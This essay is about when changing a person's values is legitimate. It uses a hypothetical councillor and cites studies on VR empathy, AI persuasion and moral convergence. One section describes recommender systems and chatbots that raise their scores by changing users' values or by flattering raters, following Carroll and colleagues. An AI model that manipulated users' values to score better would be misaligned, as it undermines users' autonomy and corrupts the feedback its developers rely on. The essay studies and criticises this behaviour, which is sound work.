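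### Childhood

Children don't consent to their upbringing and can do little to redirect it. If legitimate change required self-determination from the start, nobody would have legitimate values, including Ben before anyone tried to change his mind.

Mele also imagines Athena, who comes into existence by magic as an adult with a full set of beliefs and values and the ability to shed any of them. She did nothing to acquire her values, but if such a being is possible, Mele sees no reason to deny that she holds them autonomously. Young children's first values, like Athena's, don't replace others that they had worked out for themselves. But children can't yet shed much, so a good upbringing has to give them that ability over time.

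Indoctrination may prevent people from governing themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes accounts on which people govern themselves only if they can evaluate their motives in light of their other beliefs and desires, and adjust those motives accordingly. If indoctrination left a pupil unable to question her own attitudes, her "programmers" would in effect be governing her.

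Klenk thinks parents may often manipulate young children, because they just want the child to do something and don't explain why. This becomes less acceptable as children get better at responding to reasons. A primary school could therefore take its pupils to the wetland every spring and tell them it is precious. By the time they are fifteen, their school should also be able to tolerate a pupil who disagrees.

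### A secret that both selves would approve of

Suppose Ben has wished for years that he could love nature as his late father did. A friend who knows this puts psilocybin in his soup without asking. Ben comes to love nature as he had hoped, and when he finds out what his friend did, he is delighted. He would have agreed if his friend had asked.

The change is still illegitimate by Ammann's criterion, because Ben had no control over it. She accepts that it will sometimes rule out changes that would have been good. It would even forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless the button worked through a process that was legitimate for everybody. She thinks giving up on legitimacy would risk much worse outcomes.

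Another, more direct objection to the soup is that the friend could have asked Ben. Doctors rely on what an unconscious patient would have wanted because they can't ask. Ben might have said yes but wanted to choose the day, have someone trained in the room, or think about it for another month. His complaint is small, and he can reasonably forgive it. Beth's is much more serious because her dean knew she didn't want to change.

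### Drugs and persuasion

Some philosophers have proposed using drugs to make people morally better. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu are the best-known advocates of research into such "moral enhancement". John Harris objects that a drug preventing people from doing wrong would take away their "freedom to fall", without which there is no virtue in doing right. But a good upbringing also makes people less likely to do wrong. Sally's efforts to improve herself had made murder unthinkable for her without making her less free.

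One might instead object to how drugs change the mind. The legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel (2014) distinguish direct interventions in the mind from indirect ones. Indirect interventions, such as an argument or a film, reach people through their senses, and people have at least some control over what they make of them. Direct interventions, such as a drug or an electric current, act on the brain without going through perception. Bublitz and Merkel argue that the law should recognise a right to mental self-determination, and that direct interventions generally threaten this right more than indirect ones do.

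Farah Focquaert and Maartje Schermer (2015) agree that the difference matters, but only because it tends to coincide with whether a person takes an active part in the change, as Daniel did, or undergoes it passively. They think passive interventions are more likely to compromise a person's autonomy and disrupt their sense of who they are, though these can still be ethical with suitable safeguards.

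Neil Levy goes further towards treating the two routes alike, defending a principle of parity in *Neuroethics* (2007). On its weaker version, a reason to object to changing someone's brain is an equally strong reason to object to changing their surroundings, provided it applies to both. If it is wrong to dull Ben's judgement with a pill, it is also wrong to dull it by holding the council meeting at three in the morning.

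Levy's principle seems right, and ordinary cases support it. If Ben drinks coffee during a long hearing, it acts directly on his brain and helps him follow the arguments. A torchlit rally with drums reaches him through his eyes and ears and may make it very hard to think. Still, Bublitz and Merkel have a sensible rule of thumb for lawyers. Ben can usually recognize a speech as a speech and can walk out or answer back, but he can't do any of this with a drug slipped into his soup.

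Psilocybin is hard to place on either side because it acts directly on the brain, but any change in values seems to come about through hours of experience that the person can remember and think about. A pill that made people kinder in their sleep would give them no such experience to examine. Brian Earp (2018) argues that psychedelics, used under the right conditions, are a promising and neglected candidate for moral enhancement. He has in mind a drug that would help people who are already trying to learn and reflect, rather than replace that effort.

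This is a reasonable ideal, and it makes a psychedelic session look more like Daniel's concerts than Elsa's cult. But the drug probably also makes people more suggestible, so they are least able to examine the process during the session and have to do it before and after. Patients with electrodes in their brains have an advantage, because doctors can switch off the current and ask them what they think of the outlook it gave them. Psilocybin wears off too, but if it has changed Ben's values, they stay changed, and he has to examine his new values while he still holds them.

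### The four histories

These arguments leave several conditions that a fair process should meet. The table applies them to Ben in each of the four histories.

| | Month in the hut | Guided session | Drugged meal | Selected simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did Ben knowingly agree to the process? | Yes | Yes, though he couldn't know what it would be like | No | He agreed to wear the headset, but didn't know how the system chose the scenes |
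| Could he examine, steer and stop it? | Yes | Not for some hours, as he had accepted | No | He could stop it, but not examine or steer it |
| Did the method aim to show him reasons? | Yes | Depends on the guide | No | No, only to change his mind |
| Can he question the result afterwards? | Yes | Yes, especially with people who weren't there | Not properly, unless someone tells him about the drug | Not properly, unless someone tells him how the system chose |

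Ben has no complaint about the hut. The farmers might fairly ask him to spend time with them too before he votes, and he can easily agree.

The guided session is legitimate if the people running it take some care. On Jacobs's account, Ben can authorise the session even though he can't judge beforehand whether the change will suit him. But he should know that psilocybin may change what he cares about and make him easier to influence, and the guide should not discuss wetlands. If the guide belongs to a campaign to save this wetland and doesn't tell Ben, he hasn't consented to the session he gets.

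The drugged meal fails on every count. Telling Ben the truth later wouldn't undo the wrong, but it would give him back some control. He could stay in the hut, talk to the farmers and decide whether he still thinks the wetland is worth protecting for its own sake. His new values would influence his decision, as anybody's would. But if he kept them after a year of honest checking, he would have reasons for them that don't depend on the person who drugged him.

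The simulations are a harder case, because Ben can take off the headset whenever he likes. This gives him less control than it seems to, since nobody has told him anything that would make him want to take it off. Klenk's question about the brass band applies here as well. If Ben learned nothing about the wetland from a scene but was moved by it, the system would keep it, because it drops only the scenes that don't move him. Whoever set it up to work that way has manipulated him, even if every scene is accurate. They could fix much of this by telling Ben how the system chooses scenes, keeping the ones that don't move him and adding some from the farmers' side. They would also have to let the session end even if he still disagreed.

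## Virtual reality and AI as means of changing values

The simulations that changed Ben's mind gave him an experience of a wetland, and the system behind them selected what he saw. Technology can also change people by giving them arguments. The evidence about these three routes is very uneven. Researchers have tested virtual reality mainly as a way to supply experiences and AI mainly as a source of arguments, although a role-play or a long companionship with a chatbot is an experience too. Hardly anyone has measured what happens to people's values when a system selects what they read and watch for months.

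### Fifteen minutes of homelessness

Most early studies of virtual reality and empathy had fewer than 30 people in each group. *Building long-term empathy* (Herrera, Bailenson and colleagues, 2018) describes two larger experiments in which people experienced a story about becoming homeless. In the story, the participant loses a job, gets evicted, sleeps in a car until the police impound it, and then rides a bus all night to keep warm.

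In the first experiment, 61 people went through the story in a headset and 56 read it while imagining that it was happening to them. Both versions took about 15 minutes. Right afterwards, about 80 per cent of the headset group signed a petition for affordable housing that would raise their taxes, compared with about 60 per cent of the readers. The two groups were about equally willing to donate to a shelter.

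The researchers surveyed everyone again over the next eight weeks. On a nine-point scale of attitudes towards homeless people, the headset group's average fell from 6.56 to 6.35 and the readers' from 6.39 to 6.07. Attitudes became less favourable in both groups, but more so among the readers. The researchers hadn't measured these attitudes before the session, so we can't tell how much either version initially changed them. Some of the questions were also about facts, such as whether most homeless people could have avoided becoming homeless.

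The second experiment had 439 participants and no follow-up. It added one group that used the same simulation on an ordinary screen and another that only read facts and statistics about homelessness.

| What participants did | Empathy felt (1 to 7) | Signed the petition |
|---|---|---|
| Read facts and statistics | 4.79 | 80 of 107 (75%) |
| Read the story and imagined it | 5.31 | 66 of 104 (63%) |
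| Went through it on a screen | 5.21 | 75 of 113 (66%) |
| Went through it in a headset | 5.16 | 98 of 115 (85%) |

People who read the facts felt the least empathy but signed more often than those who imagined the story. The headset group signed most often. It clearly did better than groups given the story in other ways, but its lead over the people who read facts was not statistically significant.

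The designers' choices also mattered. Participants could pick up objects and look around, but nothing they did changed the story. In one scene on the bus, a man comes unpleasantly close. When participants rated how "evolved" the average homeless person was, from 0 to 100, the headset group gave 88 and the screen group 92. That difference could be due to chance, but Herrera and colleagues suspect it was caused by the bus scene, which is much more disturbing in a headset.

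### From feeling to value

Researchers distinguish emotional empathy, sharing what someone feels, from cognitive empathy, working out how things look to them. Martingano, Herrera and Konrath (2021), in *Virtual Reality Improves Emotional but Not Cognitive Empathy*, combined the results of many experiments and found that virtual reality increased only the emotional kind. They suggest that a vivid scene arouses feeling automatically, while understanding another person takes effort. An earlier conference report on the analysis, *Virtual Reality Can Increase Empathy* (2019), drew on 43 studies. A newer synthesis, *Exploring the Impact of Immersive Media on Prosociality*, reports a small to moderate effect overall and also finds emotional empathy more responsive. Some reviewers, however, have found that the emotional gain fades while a cognitive gain remains.

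Neither kind of empathy is a value. Values hold across situations, and the effects of virtual reality often seem narrower. In *Virtual reality perspective-taking increases cognitive empathy for specific others* (van Loon, Bailenson and colleagues, 2018), 180 students played games for real stakes with a supposed partner. Some had first experienced a day in the partner's life, and others a day in someone else's. Only the first group became more inclined to take the partner's perspective. In the trial reported in *Virtual Reality Increases Empathy but Not Donations Towards Child Refugees* (Martingano, Henritze and colleagues, 2020), participants reported a lasting increase in empathy but gave no more money.

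Two earlier studies that Herrera and colleagues review are closer to Ben's case. People who cut down a virtual tree reported stronger intentions to protect the environment, and still did a week later. People who played a cow bound for slaughter or a coral in acidifying water felt more connected to nature, but this effect had weakened after a week. A week is too short to show that either group's values changed.

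Simulations can also backfire. When researchers played people intrusive noises for 15 minutes to simulate schizophrenia, the listeners' attitudes towards people with schizophrenia got worse. *Disrupting the "empathy machine"* describes research in which people who took a competitor's perspective became less empathetic towards them. That is a reason for caution with Anna and Ben, who oppose each other on the council.

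### What persuasion experiments measure

The experiments on AI are far larger, but nearly all of them test arguments. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers told each model which position to argue for. A conversation lasted nine minutes on average and, in a typical condition, moved people's agreement by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained 36 to 42 per cent of the initial effect.

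Models moved people most, by 10.6 points, when researchers instructed them to offer plenty of evidence. Models told simply to be persuasive moved people by 8.3 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, which are more personal strategies, both did worse than this simple instruction. Moral reframing presents a position in terms of the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing is a non-judgemental exchange about personal experience.

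The most persuasive models were often less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. But a model instructed to make things up was no more persuasive, so the errors may be a by-product of making so many claims.

In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had AI models argue for leading candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. The conversations changed people's preferences by more than video advertisements typically do, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Two commentators quoted by Nature Asia (2025) warn that models can spread inaccuracies unevenly, even when instructed to be truthful, because they "know" more about some things than others. Later models are stronger still,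 and in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI was more persuasive than elite debaters, including four world champions.

These experiments show that AI can change what people conclude from the values they already have, much as a survey about floods could change Ben's vote. Nobody in the experiments encountered what they were judging, so the results can't show whether an experience would change their values, or whether such a change would be an insight. The results do suggest that discussing an experience with a chatbot soon afterwards could strongly influence how people interpret it, as talking to a guide can after a psychedelic session.

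### An experiment on moral judgements

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring values, though it also used arguments. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. For half the cases they discussed, a chatbot tried to change their rating. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 on the nine-point scale and for strictness if it was below 5. For the other half, a different chatbot discussed only non-moral topics.

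Two weeks later, ratings that initially averaged 7.5 had fallen to 6.8, and those that initially averaged 3.2 had risen to 4.7. The control ratings hardly changed. However, extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle anyway, and the control cases couldn't have revealed this because their ratings averaged about 5.5. Teng and colleagues report that separate checks ruled out this explanation, but only 26 people contributed to the upward shift.

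It is also too early to call the result a change in values. Someone who really had a stricter standard about favouring relatives should apply it to new cases, but participants only rated the same cases again. How severely they wanted to punish the wrongdoers changed much less consistently.

The design does show how easily a machine could produce convergence. If Anna had given the manager a 7 and Ben a 3, the chatbot would have argued for a lower rating with Anna and a higher one with Ben. Their ratings would have converged only because the researchers told it to push ratings towards the middle of the scale. Participants found both chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that participants didn't notice the persuasion. This is indirect evidence at best, since people can notice that someone is arguing with them and not mind.

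### AI as a mediator

In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on an AI mediator that did not take sides. Members of a group wrote their opinions on a political question. The mediator drafted a statement that it predicted the whole group would support, then revised it in response to their criticism. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and their views were closer together after the discussion. Such a mediator is fairer than an AI that argues for one side, but it may not change people's values. People can support a statement because its wording accommodates everyone, and their views on a policy can move closer through compromise or new information.

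Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, tested a more modest kind of help, in which an AI assistant gave one person in a divisive online conversation suggestions for phrasing messages better. That person could edit or ignore the suggestions. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let political opponents have their say, but neither changed their policy position. A council might well prefer this to convergence, since Anna and Ben can treat each other decently while still disagreeing about the wetland.

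### What people ask of a chatbot

Outside experiments, people often invite an AI to judge for them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for those that might distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. The severe category for value judgements, in which users systematically handed their moral judgement over to Claude, covered between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand conversations. Typically, these users asked questions such as "am I wrong" and accepted the verdict.

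The researchers found no case in which a user's value judgements had demonstrably become distorted. However, they could detect such a case only if the user recognised the harm within the same conversation, and a user who had fully adopted Claude's values would have seen nothing to regret. They also looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow anyone's values over months. This matters especially for users who treated Claude as a therapist or a romantic partner, because for them it might most resemble a formative relationship.

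In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. This is a problem for developers who train their systems on such ratings.

### When changing the user raises the score

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give a formal account of the problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Developers commonly train a system to maximise a reward function, which rates each action in each situation with a number, and they usually assume that this function stays fixed. Carroll and colleagues let it depend on a person's "cognitive state", which includes values, beliefs and moods, and let the system's actions change that state. A developer then has to decide which state's ratings count.

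Suppose a system chooses what Ben watches on two evenings. It can show him football, which leaves him as he is, or a film that permanently changes what he cares about. The original Ben rates an evening of football at 4 and the film at 1. The changed Ben rates football at 1 and the film at 9.

| Plan | Scored by his original values | Each evening scored by his values at the time | Both evenings scored by his values at the end |
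|---|---|---|---|
| Football twice | 4 + 4 = 8 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| Film twice | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 9 = 10 | 9 + 9 = 18 |

If developers score a system by Ben's satisfaction, either as he goes along or at the end, it will show him the film, because changing what satisfies him raises its score. If they score it by his original values, it will show him football. Showing one of each never gets the top score.

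The numbers are the same whatever the film is about. Scoring by Ben's original values protects him if the film draws him into a conspiracy theory, but it also keeps him from growing if the film shows him what lives in the wetland and he comes to care about it for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues also point out that the mathematics alone may not determine which changes are good. In their example, a man called Bob rates his first exposure to conspiracy theories at −100 and each later one at +100, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead gains by exposing him.

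Serving a person's original values can cause trouble in two further ways. First, if Bob already believes in conspiracies when the developers record his values, the system will try to keep him believing in them and to restore those beliefs if he loses them. Second, a person's original values may call for a change. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that serves his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

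Existing systems resemble parts of this model. Recommender systems often count clicks as they happen, which is like scoring each evening by Ben's values at the time. Chatbot developers often ask people to rate finished answers, which is closer to scoring by his values at the end. These ratings can reward a chatbot for flattering the raters.

### Remedies and what they cost

Carroll and colleagues compare eight scoring rules, including the three in the table. They conclude that each either risks rewarding unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. The other five have these costs:

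| Rule | Cost |
|---|---|
| Score by the values Ben would have developed without the system | It gives up on helping him improve on those values, and may still reward unwanted influence |
| Allow no change in his values that wouldn't have happened anyway | The system may have to do almost nothing |
| Plan only one step ahead | The system becomes less capable, and clickbait still pays at once |
| Pick one set of values as the correct one | Somebody has to pick it, and serving it may still change Ben's values |
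| Act only if all the values Ben might come to hold rate the result at least as highly as having no system | The system may have to do nothing |

The last rule would exclude both the wetland film and the conspiracy film, although it sounds the most attractive. By his original values, Ben rates watching football at 8 and the film plan at only 2, so the rule would exclude the film if he would watch football without the system. If the system averaged Ben's ratings from before and after his values change, as Pettigrew proposes, the developers would have to choose the weights.

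All these rules score what happens by how Ben's present or possible selves rate it. None of them includes his rating of the change itself, a limitation Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. Ben might be glad to watch films he expects to dislike, but object to a system that drops every film that fails to move him. That objection would count under Ammann's criterion because it concerns his control over the process.

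Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, try to make such concerns part of what developers aim for. They treat alignment as governing how people's preferences change over time, and distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and values. A developer could then let a system influence Ben's taste in films fairly freely but be much more careful with his values. Kanwal and Tran want changes in values to be coherent, grounded in evidence, protected from manipulation and endorsed on reflection. But developers would have to measure all this, and a person who endorses a change afterwards may do so because of the change itself.

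### What AI adds to older kinds of influence

Parents, priests and newspapers have always changed people's values. The evidence is mixed on whether AI is more persuasive when it tailors its message to each person, an ability that people often assume makes it different from these older influences. Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation added only 0.43 points on average. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. However, Teng and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters when it had personal information about its audience.

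These experiments tailored a message or a conversation. A system that watches Ben's reactions for months has far more information about him, and could change his values through influences too weak for a short trial to detect. Suppose its selections move his score for the wetland 1 per cent of the way towards 10 each day. Starting from 2, he would reach about 8.7 after six months. But influence also fades. In Hackenburg's experiment, about 40 per cent of the effect remained after a month, which is equivalent to losing about 3 per cent a day. If Ben's score also drifts back towards 2 at that rate, it will never rise above 4. He would still vote to drain the wetland, and his score would fall again once the selections stopped. Nobody knows whether changes in values fade as quickly as changes in political opinion.

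Scale is a clearer difference. Teng and colleagues cite an estimate that ChatGPT alone has 900 million weekly users. If most people in the district consult one assistant, a slight bias in it pushes them all the same way, and Anna and Ben may come to agree partly because they use the same assistant. A newspaper can have this effect too, but critics can read and quote what its readers saw. Private conversations with an assistant are harder to criticise because no outsider sees them all.

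However, AI needn't lead to a single dominant influence. Hackenburg and colleagues used records of past conversations to select the most persuasive replies from a small, freely available model. This raised the model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as that of a much larger commercial model. Campaigns for and against draining the wetland could both afford something similar, and might drive the council further apart.

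### Making such systems fairer

The simplest improvement is to tell people what a system is trying to do. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that disclosure can make a difference when a chatbot tries to correct people's misconceptions about economics. But disclosure isn't enough, since the AI in Lin's experiments persuaded voters who knew it would try to. Teng and colleagues also describe a study in which a biased writing assistant shifted people's attitudes even after a warning. Ben could do more with an account of how the system chooses his scenes than with a general warning.

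A system could also work towards goals that the user sets. Ben might ask it to help him understand the wetland dispute. He can want this without wanting to end up on either side. Sharma and colleagues similarly think that people have to discover their values for themselves and that an assistant should help them do so. But goals change too. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later asks it to order fast food. Developers would have to let users set rules for their later selves and say when those selves may override the rules.

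The most direct safeguard against a one-sided selection is to give Ben and Anna two simulations, one of the wetland and one of a family who need the land. The order can affect their final views, so the council could choose it by lot or repeat both simulations in reverse order. Ben can't tell from a simulation what its designers left out, so it would also help if Anna and the farmers each checked the one the other side preferred. Ben could discover some of the omissions himself by visiting the real wetland and a real farm before he votes.

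## Whether shared experience produces agreement, and what the agreement is worth

Suppose the council does all this properly. Anna and Ben each go through both simulations, visit the wetland and stay on a farm, and nobody pushes them towards an answer. They still might not agree. If they did, people who stayed at home could fairly ask why that agreement should matter to them.

### Smith's argument that rational people would agree

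In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith gave a well-known argument for expecting agreement. He held that to call something desirable is to say that everyone would want it if they were fully rational. For Smith, fully rational people have no false beliefs, know all the relevant facts and deliberate well, which includes vividly imagining the alternatives. Experience could help with the imagining, as it does on full-information accounts of a person's good. But Smith went further than those accounts by claiming that all possible fully rational people would want the same things.

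Smith's claim that rational people would converge in their desires allows them to like different drinks. If Anna prefers wine and Ben prefers beer, they can agree that each of them has reason to go where their own drink is good. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, replies that this works only for tastes, and borrows a distinction from Allan Gibbard to explain why. Gibbard dislikes spinach but would happily eat it if he came to like it, whereas he doesn't want to be cruel even if he came to enjoy it. His dislike of spinach is therefore a taste, and his opposition to cruelty is an ideal. For Smith to be right, rational people would have to agree about which of their preferences are ideals, and also share the same ideals.

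Anna wants the council to protect the wetland even if she stops caring about it one day. If Ben's time in the hut has only given him a taste for marshes, he would be content for the council to drain this one once the taste wore off. They would vote the same way this year but still disagree about whether the wetland should be protected regardless of how they feel about it.

Smith's evidence was historical. People once disagreed bitterly about slavery and women's rights, argument helped settle these disputes, and he thought the best explanation was that people were discovering moral truths. Sobel answers that much of the argument that produced agreement in the past contained factual mistakes, relied on religious authority or addressed people who were in no position to object. Smith's claim also covers every possible rational person, so a society that killed its dissenters would not thereby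 make its views right. Hassan quotes a related doubt from Bernard Williams, who thought that the way the world is may explain why scientists come to agree, but that nothing similar would explain agreement in ethics, even if everyone agreed.

In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) concedes that his original defence failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, a utilitarian and a contractualist, who each study the other's premises carefully and reject them. We could not say which of them reasoned badly without already knowing which moral view is correct. The same is true of two people who spend a month in the same hut and come home with opposite opinions.

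Smith now argues for a more limited convergence. On his account, an ideal agent reliably does what she has most reason to do. Other people could prevent this, and so could she, since what she wants this year may lead her to obstruct what she will want in ten years. Her success is most secure if all agents want everyone to be able to learn and to get what they want, and also want not to interfere with one another. Smith concludes that every ideal agent has these two desires, though he postpones arguing that this is the best conception of an ideal agent. Beyond these, their desires may differ greatly. If he is right, an ideally rational Anna and Ben would agree not to drug each other's food, but they might disagree about the wetland for the rest of their lives.

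### Why more experience might drive people apart

In their Forethought essay on convergence, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill are more pessimistic than Smith. They attribute today's agreement partly to the usefulness of health and wealth for almost any purpose, and partly to the fact that hardly anyone has reflected for long. Two people who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles.

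A note to the Forethought essay models reflection as a random walk. The expected gap between two people's views then grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection leaves them ten times as far apart. But the model assumes that nothing pulls their views together, which is the point in dispute. The truth could exert a common pull that stops the gap from growing, but so could human nature or a shared experience, such as a retreat that everybody attends.

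The evidence from recent history is mixed. In the World Values Survey, countries tend to become more secular and put more weight on self-expression as they grow richer. But Moorhouse and MacAskill mention a 2024 study by Jackson and Medvedev in which Western countries and the rest of the world moved apart over 40 years on matters such as divorce, homosexuality and euthanasia. They add that they haven't vetted the study, and that the result of any such comparison depends on which values the researchers choose.

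New technology may also give people more to disagree about. Two people who agree that only pleasure matters still have to decide which pleasures are best, and future minds may be capable of pleasures that nobody has yet felt. Some may be open only to beings who have changed so much that they are no longer recognisably the same people. If Anna has some of these experiences and Ben has others, each will form convictions that the other can't check.

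Whether shared experience would lead people to agree depends partly on what morality is. Moral realists believe in moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks of them. If people can perceive such truths in experience, as Hammond believes, those who have the same experiences should tend towards the same view. Moorhouse and MacAskill allow that if having a good experience inclines anyone to believe it is good, even aliens and AI systems might come to agree with us.

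But realism doesn't guarantee this. Moral truths might be like mathematical truths, in which case a month in a hut would be no better a way to learn them than a month in a library. They might also strike most people as strange and unwelcome. Internalists think that a sincere moral belief always motivates a person to some extent. If they are right, people may avoid experiences that would give them inconvenient beliefs, much as they avoid a lecture about giving to charity. Externalists think that someone can hold a moral belief without being motivated by it. If they are right, Ben's beliefs about value could change without his values changing. He could come home convinced that the wetland matters for its own sake and still vote to drain it because he would rather have the money.

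Suppose there are no such independent truths. On the simplest subjectivist view, an outcome is better from Ben's standpoint if he prefers it. Staying in the hut can then change his standard but can't reveal that the old one was mistaken, and whether he ends up closer to Anna depends on how alike their minds are. More sophisticated subjectivists look to what people would prefer after an idealised process of reflection, but people would have to choose the process, and they may choose differently. Ben may think nobody has reflected properly on wetlands without spending a month beside one, while a farmer may think a month of solitude impairs judgement. They could disagree about this without either being mistaken about the facts.

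Some readers of the essay replied that after reflection they would want other people to get what those people want, which would bring everyone's aims closer together. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this hope to a six-year-old's certainty that he and a classmate will be best friends forever.

These arguments are persuasive on the essay's question of whether people would agree closely enough to bring about nearly the best possible future. The council needs much less agreement than that. Anna and Ben will vote together if both their scores are above 5, even if one is at 6 and the other at 10. Since they have similar brains and are looking at the same cranes, it would not be surprising if a month in the hut moved them both in the same direction. It is harder to say what their agreement would prove.

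### What a thousand converts prove

Suppose the claim that the wetland is worth protecting for its own sake is either true or false, and an observer starts with even odds. Suppose also that a month in the hut persuades people 80 per cent of the time if the claim is true and 20 per cent of the time if it is false. One convert multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the observer should think the claim 80 per cent likely. A second convert who judged independently multiplies the odds by 4 again. Each visitor who comes home unpersuaded divides the odds by 4.

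If the hut, like the grass-counting pill, persuades 80 per cent of people whether or not the claim is true, then a thousand converts give the observer no reason to become more or less confident in the claim.

In a third case, all the visitors adopt the conclusion of a single guide, who accepts the claim 80 per cent of the time if it is true and 20 per cent of the time if it is false. The observer then learns only what the guide thinks from their agreement.

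| Converts | Each judges independently | The hut persuades 80% either way | Everyone follows one guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 2 | 16 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 5 | 1,024 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 1,000 | Practically certain | 1 to 1 | 4 to 1 |

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, makes the general point with the example of a guru and his slavish followers. A follower's agreement adds nothing if he is just as likely to agree when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right. This holds even if he agrees only 40 per cent of the time, as long as the rate is the same in both cases. A follower who sometimes catches the guru's mistakes does add something. Suppose that once Anna has been persuaded, Ben will agree with her 90 per cent of the time if she is right and 60 per cent of the time if she is wrong. His agreement multiplies the odds that she is right by 0.9/0.6 =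 1.5, from 4:1 to 6:1.

Jennifer Lackey has objected that followers often deserve more credit than this. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* illustrates her point with Chad, a student who copies Beth's answer in a logic exam. If Chad first made sure that Beth is good at logic, his copying is some evidence that she is. Likewise, a visitor who checked the guide's record before trusting her adds a little support to the guide's opinion. But Barnett argues that the number of people who agree adds no evidence when an observer could have predicted their agreement with certainty. In his example, millions of people judge a chick's sex by how it struts, and one woman judges by how it moves its head. Both methods are 90 per cent reliable, and everyone applies their method perfectly. If the millions say male and the woman says female, an onlooker should regard the two answers as equally likely.

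Unanimity can even be a bad sign. Suppose twenty people go to the hut and all come back persuaded, and the observer had thought beforehand that there was a 10 per cent chance that a guide was deciding for everyone. Even if the claim is true, and each person judging independently has a 0.8 chance of being persuaded, the chance that all twenty would agree is only about 1 per cent. So the result suggests a guide. Allowing for both possibilities, the odds in favour of the claim are about 4.5 to 1, hardly better than for a single convert. If 16 of the 20 had agreed, the observer could have ruled out a guide whom everybody follows, and the evidence would have been much stronger.

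Sending more people also cannot remove a doubt about the experience itself. Suppose the observer thinks the hut is equally likely to be informative, persuading 80 per cent of people if the claim is true and 20 per cent if it is false, or to persuade 80 per cent either way. A thousand people go and about 800 return persuaded. If the claim is true, she would expect this result from either kind of hut, but if it is false, she would expect it only from the second kind, to which she gave a probability of a half. The odds therefore rise to 2 to 1, and sending more people will not raise them further. Even if she gave the second kind a probability of only 10 per cent, the limit would be 10 to 1. After the first few converts, she would learn more by sending people to the gravel pit than to the hut.

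### Agreement by unlike routes

Agreement is stronger evidence for a view when people reach it in ways that are unlikely to go wrong for the same reason. Suppose Ben is persuaded by his month in the hut, a hydrologist by thirty years of measuring the water, and a farmer's daughter by growing up next to the place and resenting it. If each was four times as likely to be persuaded if the view is right as if it is wrong, and the three routes are independent, then even odds that the view is right become 64 to 1. If all three had been persuaded on the same retreat with the same guide, the odds would be only 4 to 1, because their agreement would count as a single piece of evidence.

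We can easily overestimate how independent people are of each other. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, distinguish several ways in which two doctors who give the same diagnosis may depend on each other. They may have read the same test results, talked to each other or had the same training. Anna and Ben could have seen the same cranes, discussed them over dinner and watched the same nature programmes as children. Each of these would make their answers alike, so an observer can't tell from the agreement alone which one caused it. Pilditch and colleagues also report that people tend to overlook the redundancy when sources share evidence.

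Repeating one route can be informative. If an instrument might be producing random numbers, getting the same reading several times is a reason to trust it, and sometimes a better reason than one reading from a different instrument. Similarly, if visitors to the hut keep coming home with the same opinion, the hut is probably having some definite effect on them. But a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees also gives steady readings, so if an experience may push people in one direction, only a different route can provide a check. Some dependence is still tolerable, since Jaksland shows that a majority can be more reliable than its average member when the dependence among voters is moderate.

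Even very different routes may have a distant cause in common. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, describe someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia and then learns that a pill gave her this belief. The belief might still be true by luck, but she no longer has any reason to hold it. Natural selection would undermine most moral beliefs in the same way if, as Sinhababu argues, it shaped them regardless of whether they were true. If selection gave nearly everyone a fondness for open water and greenery, the views of the hydrologist, the farmer's daughter and Ben would all share a cause of this kind. This argument is very controversial, and it threatens Ben's earlier opinion as much as his later one. But it does mean that agreement among human beings, however they reach it, can't by itself show that a value is more than a human value.

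### Those who volunteer and those who refuse

The calculations so far don't account for how people came to be in the hut. In practice, people choose to go, and many of them may already lean towards the result, as in the psychedelic trials.

Suppose the district has 1,000 adults and 200 volunteer for the hut. Of these, 140 already want to protect the wetland, and another 20 change their minds there. Campaigners can truthfully announce that 80 per cent of those who have been to the wetland want to protect it, though only 20 of those 160 supporters were persuaded by going. If 240 of the 800 who stayed at home also want to protect it, support in the district has risen from 38 per cent to 40 per cent.

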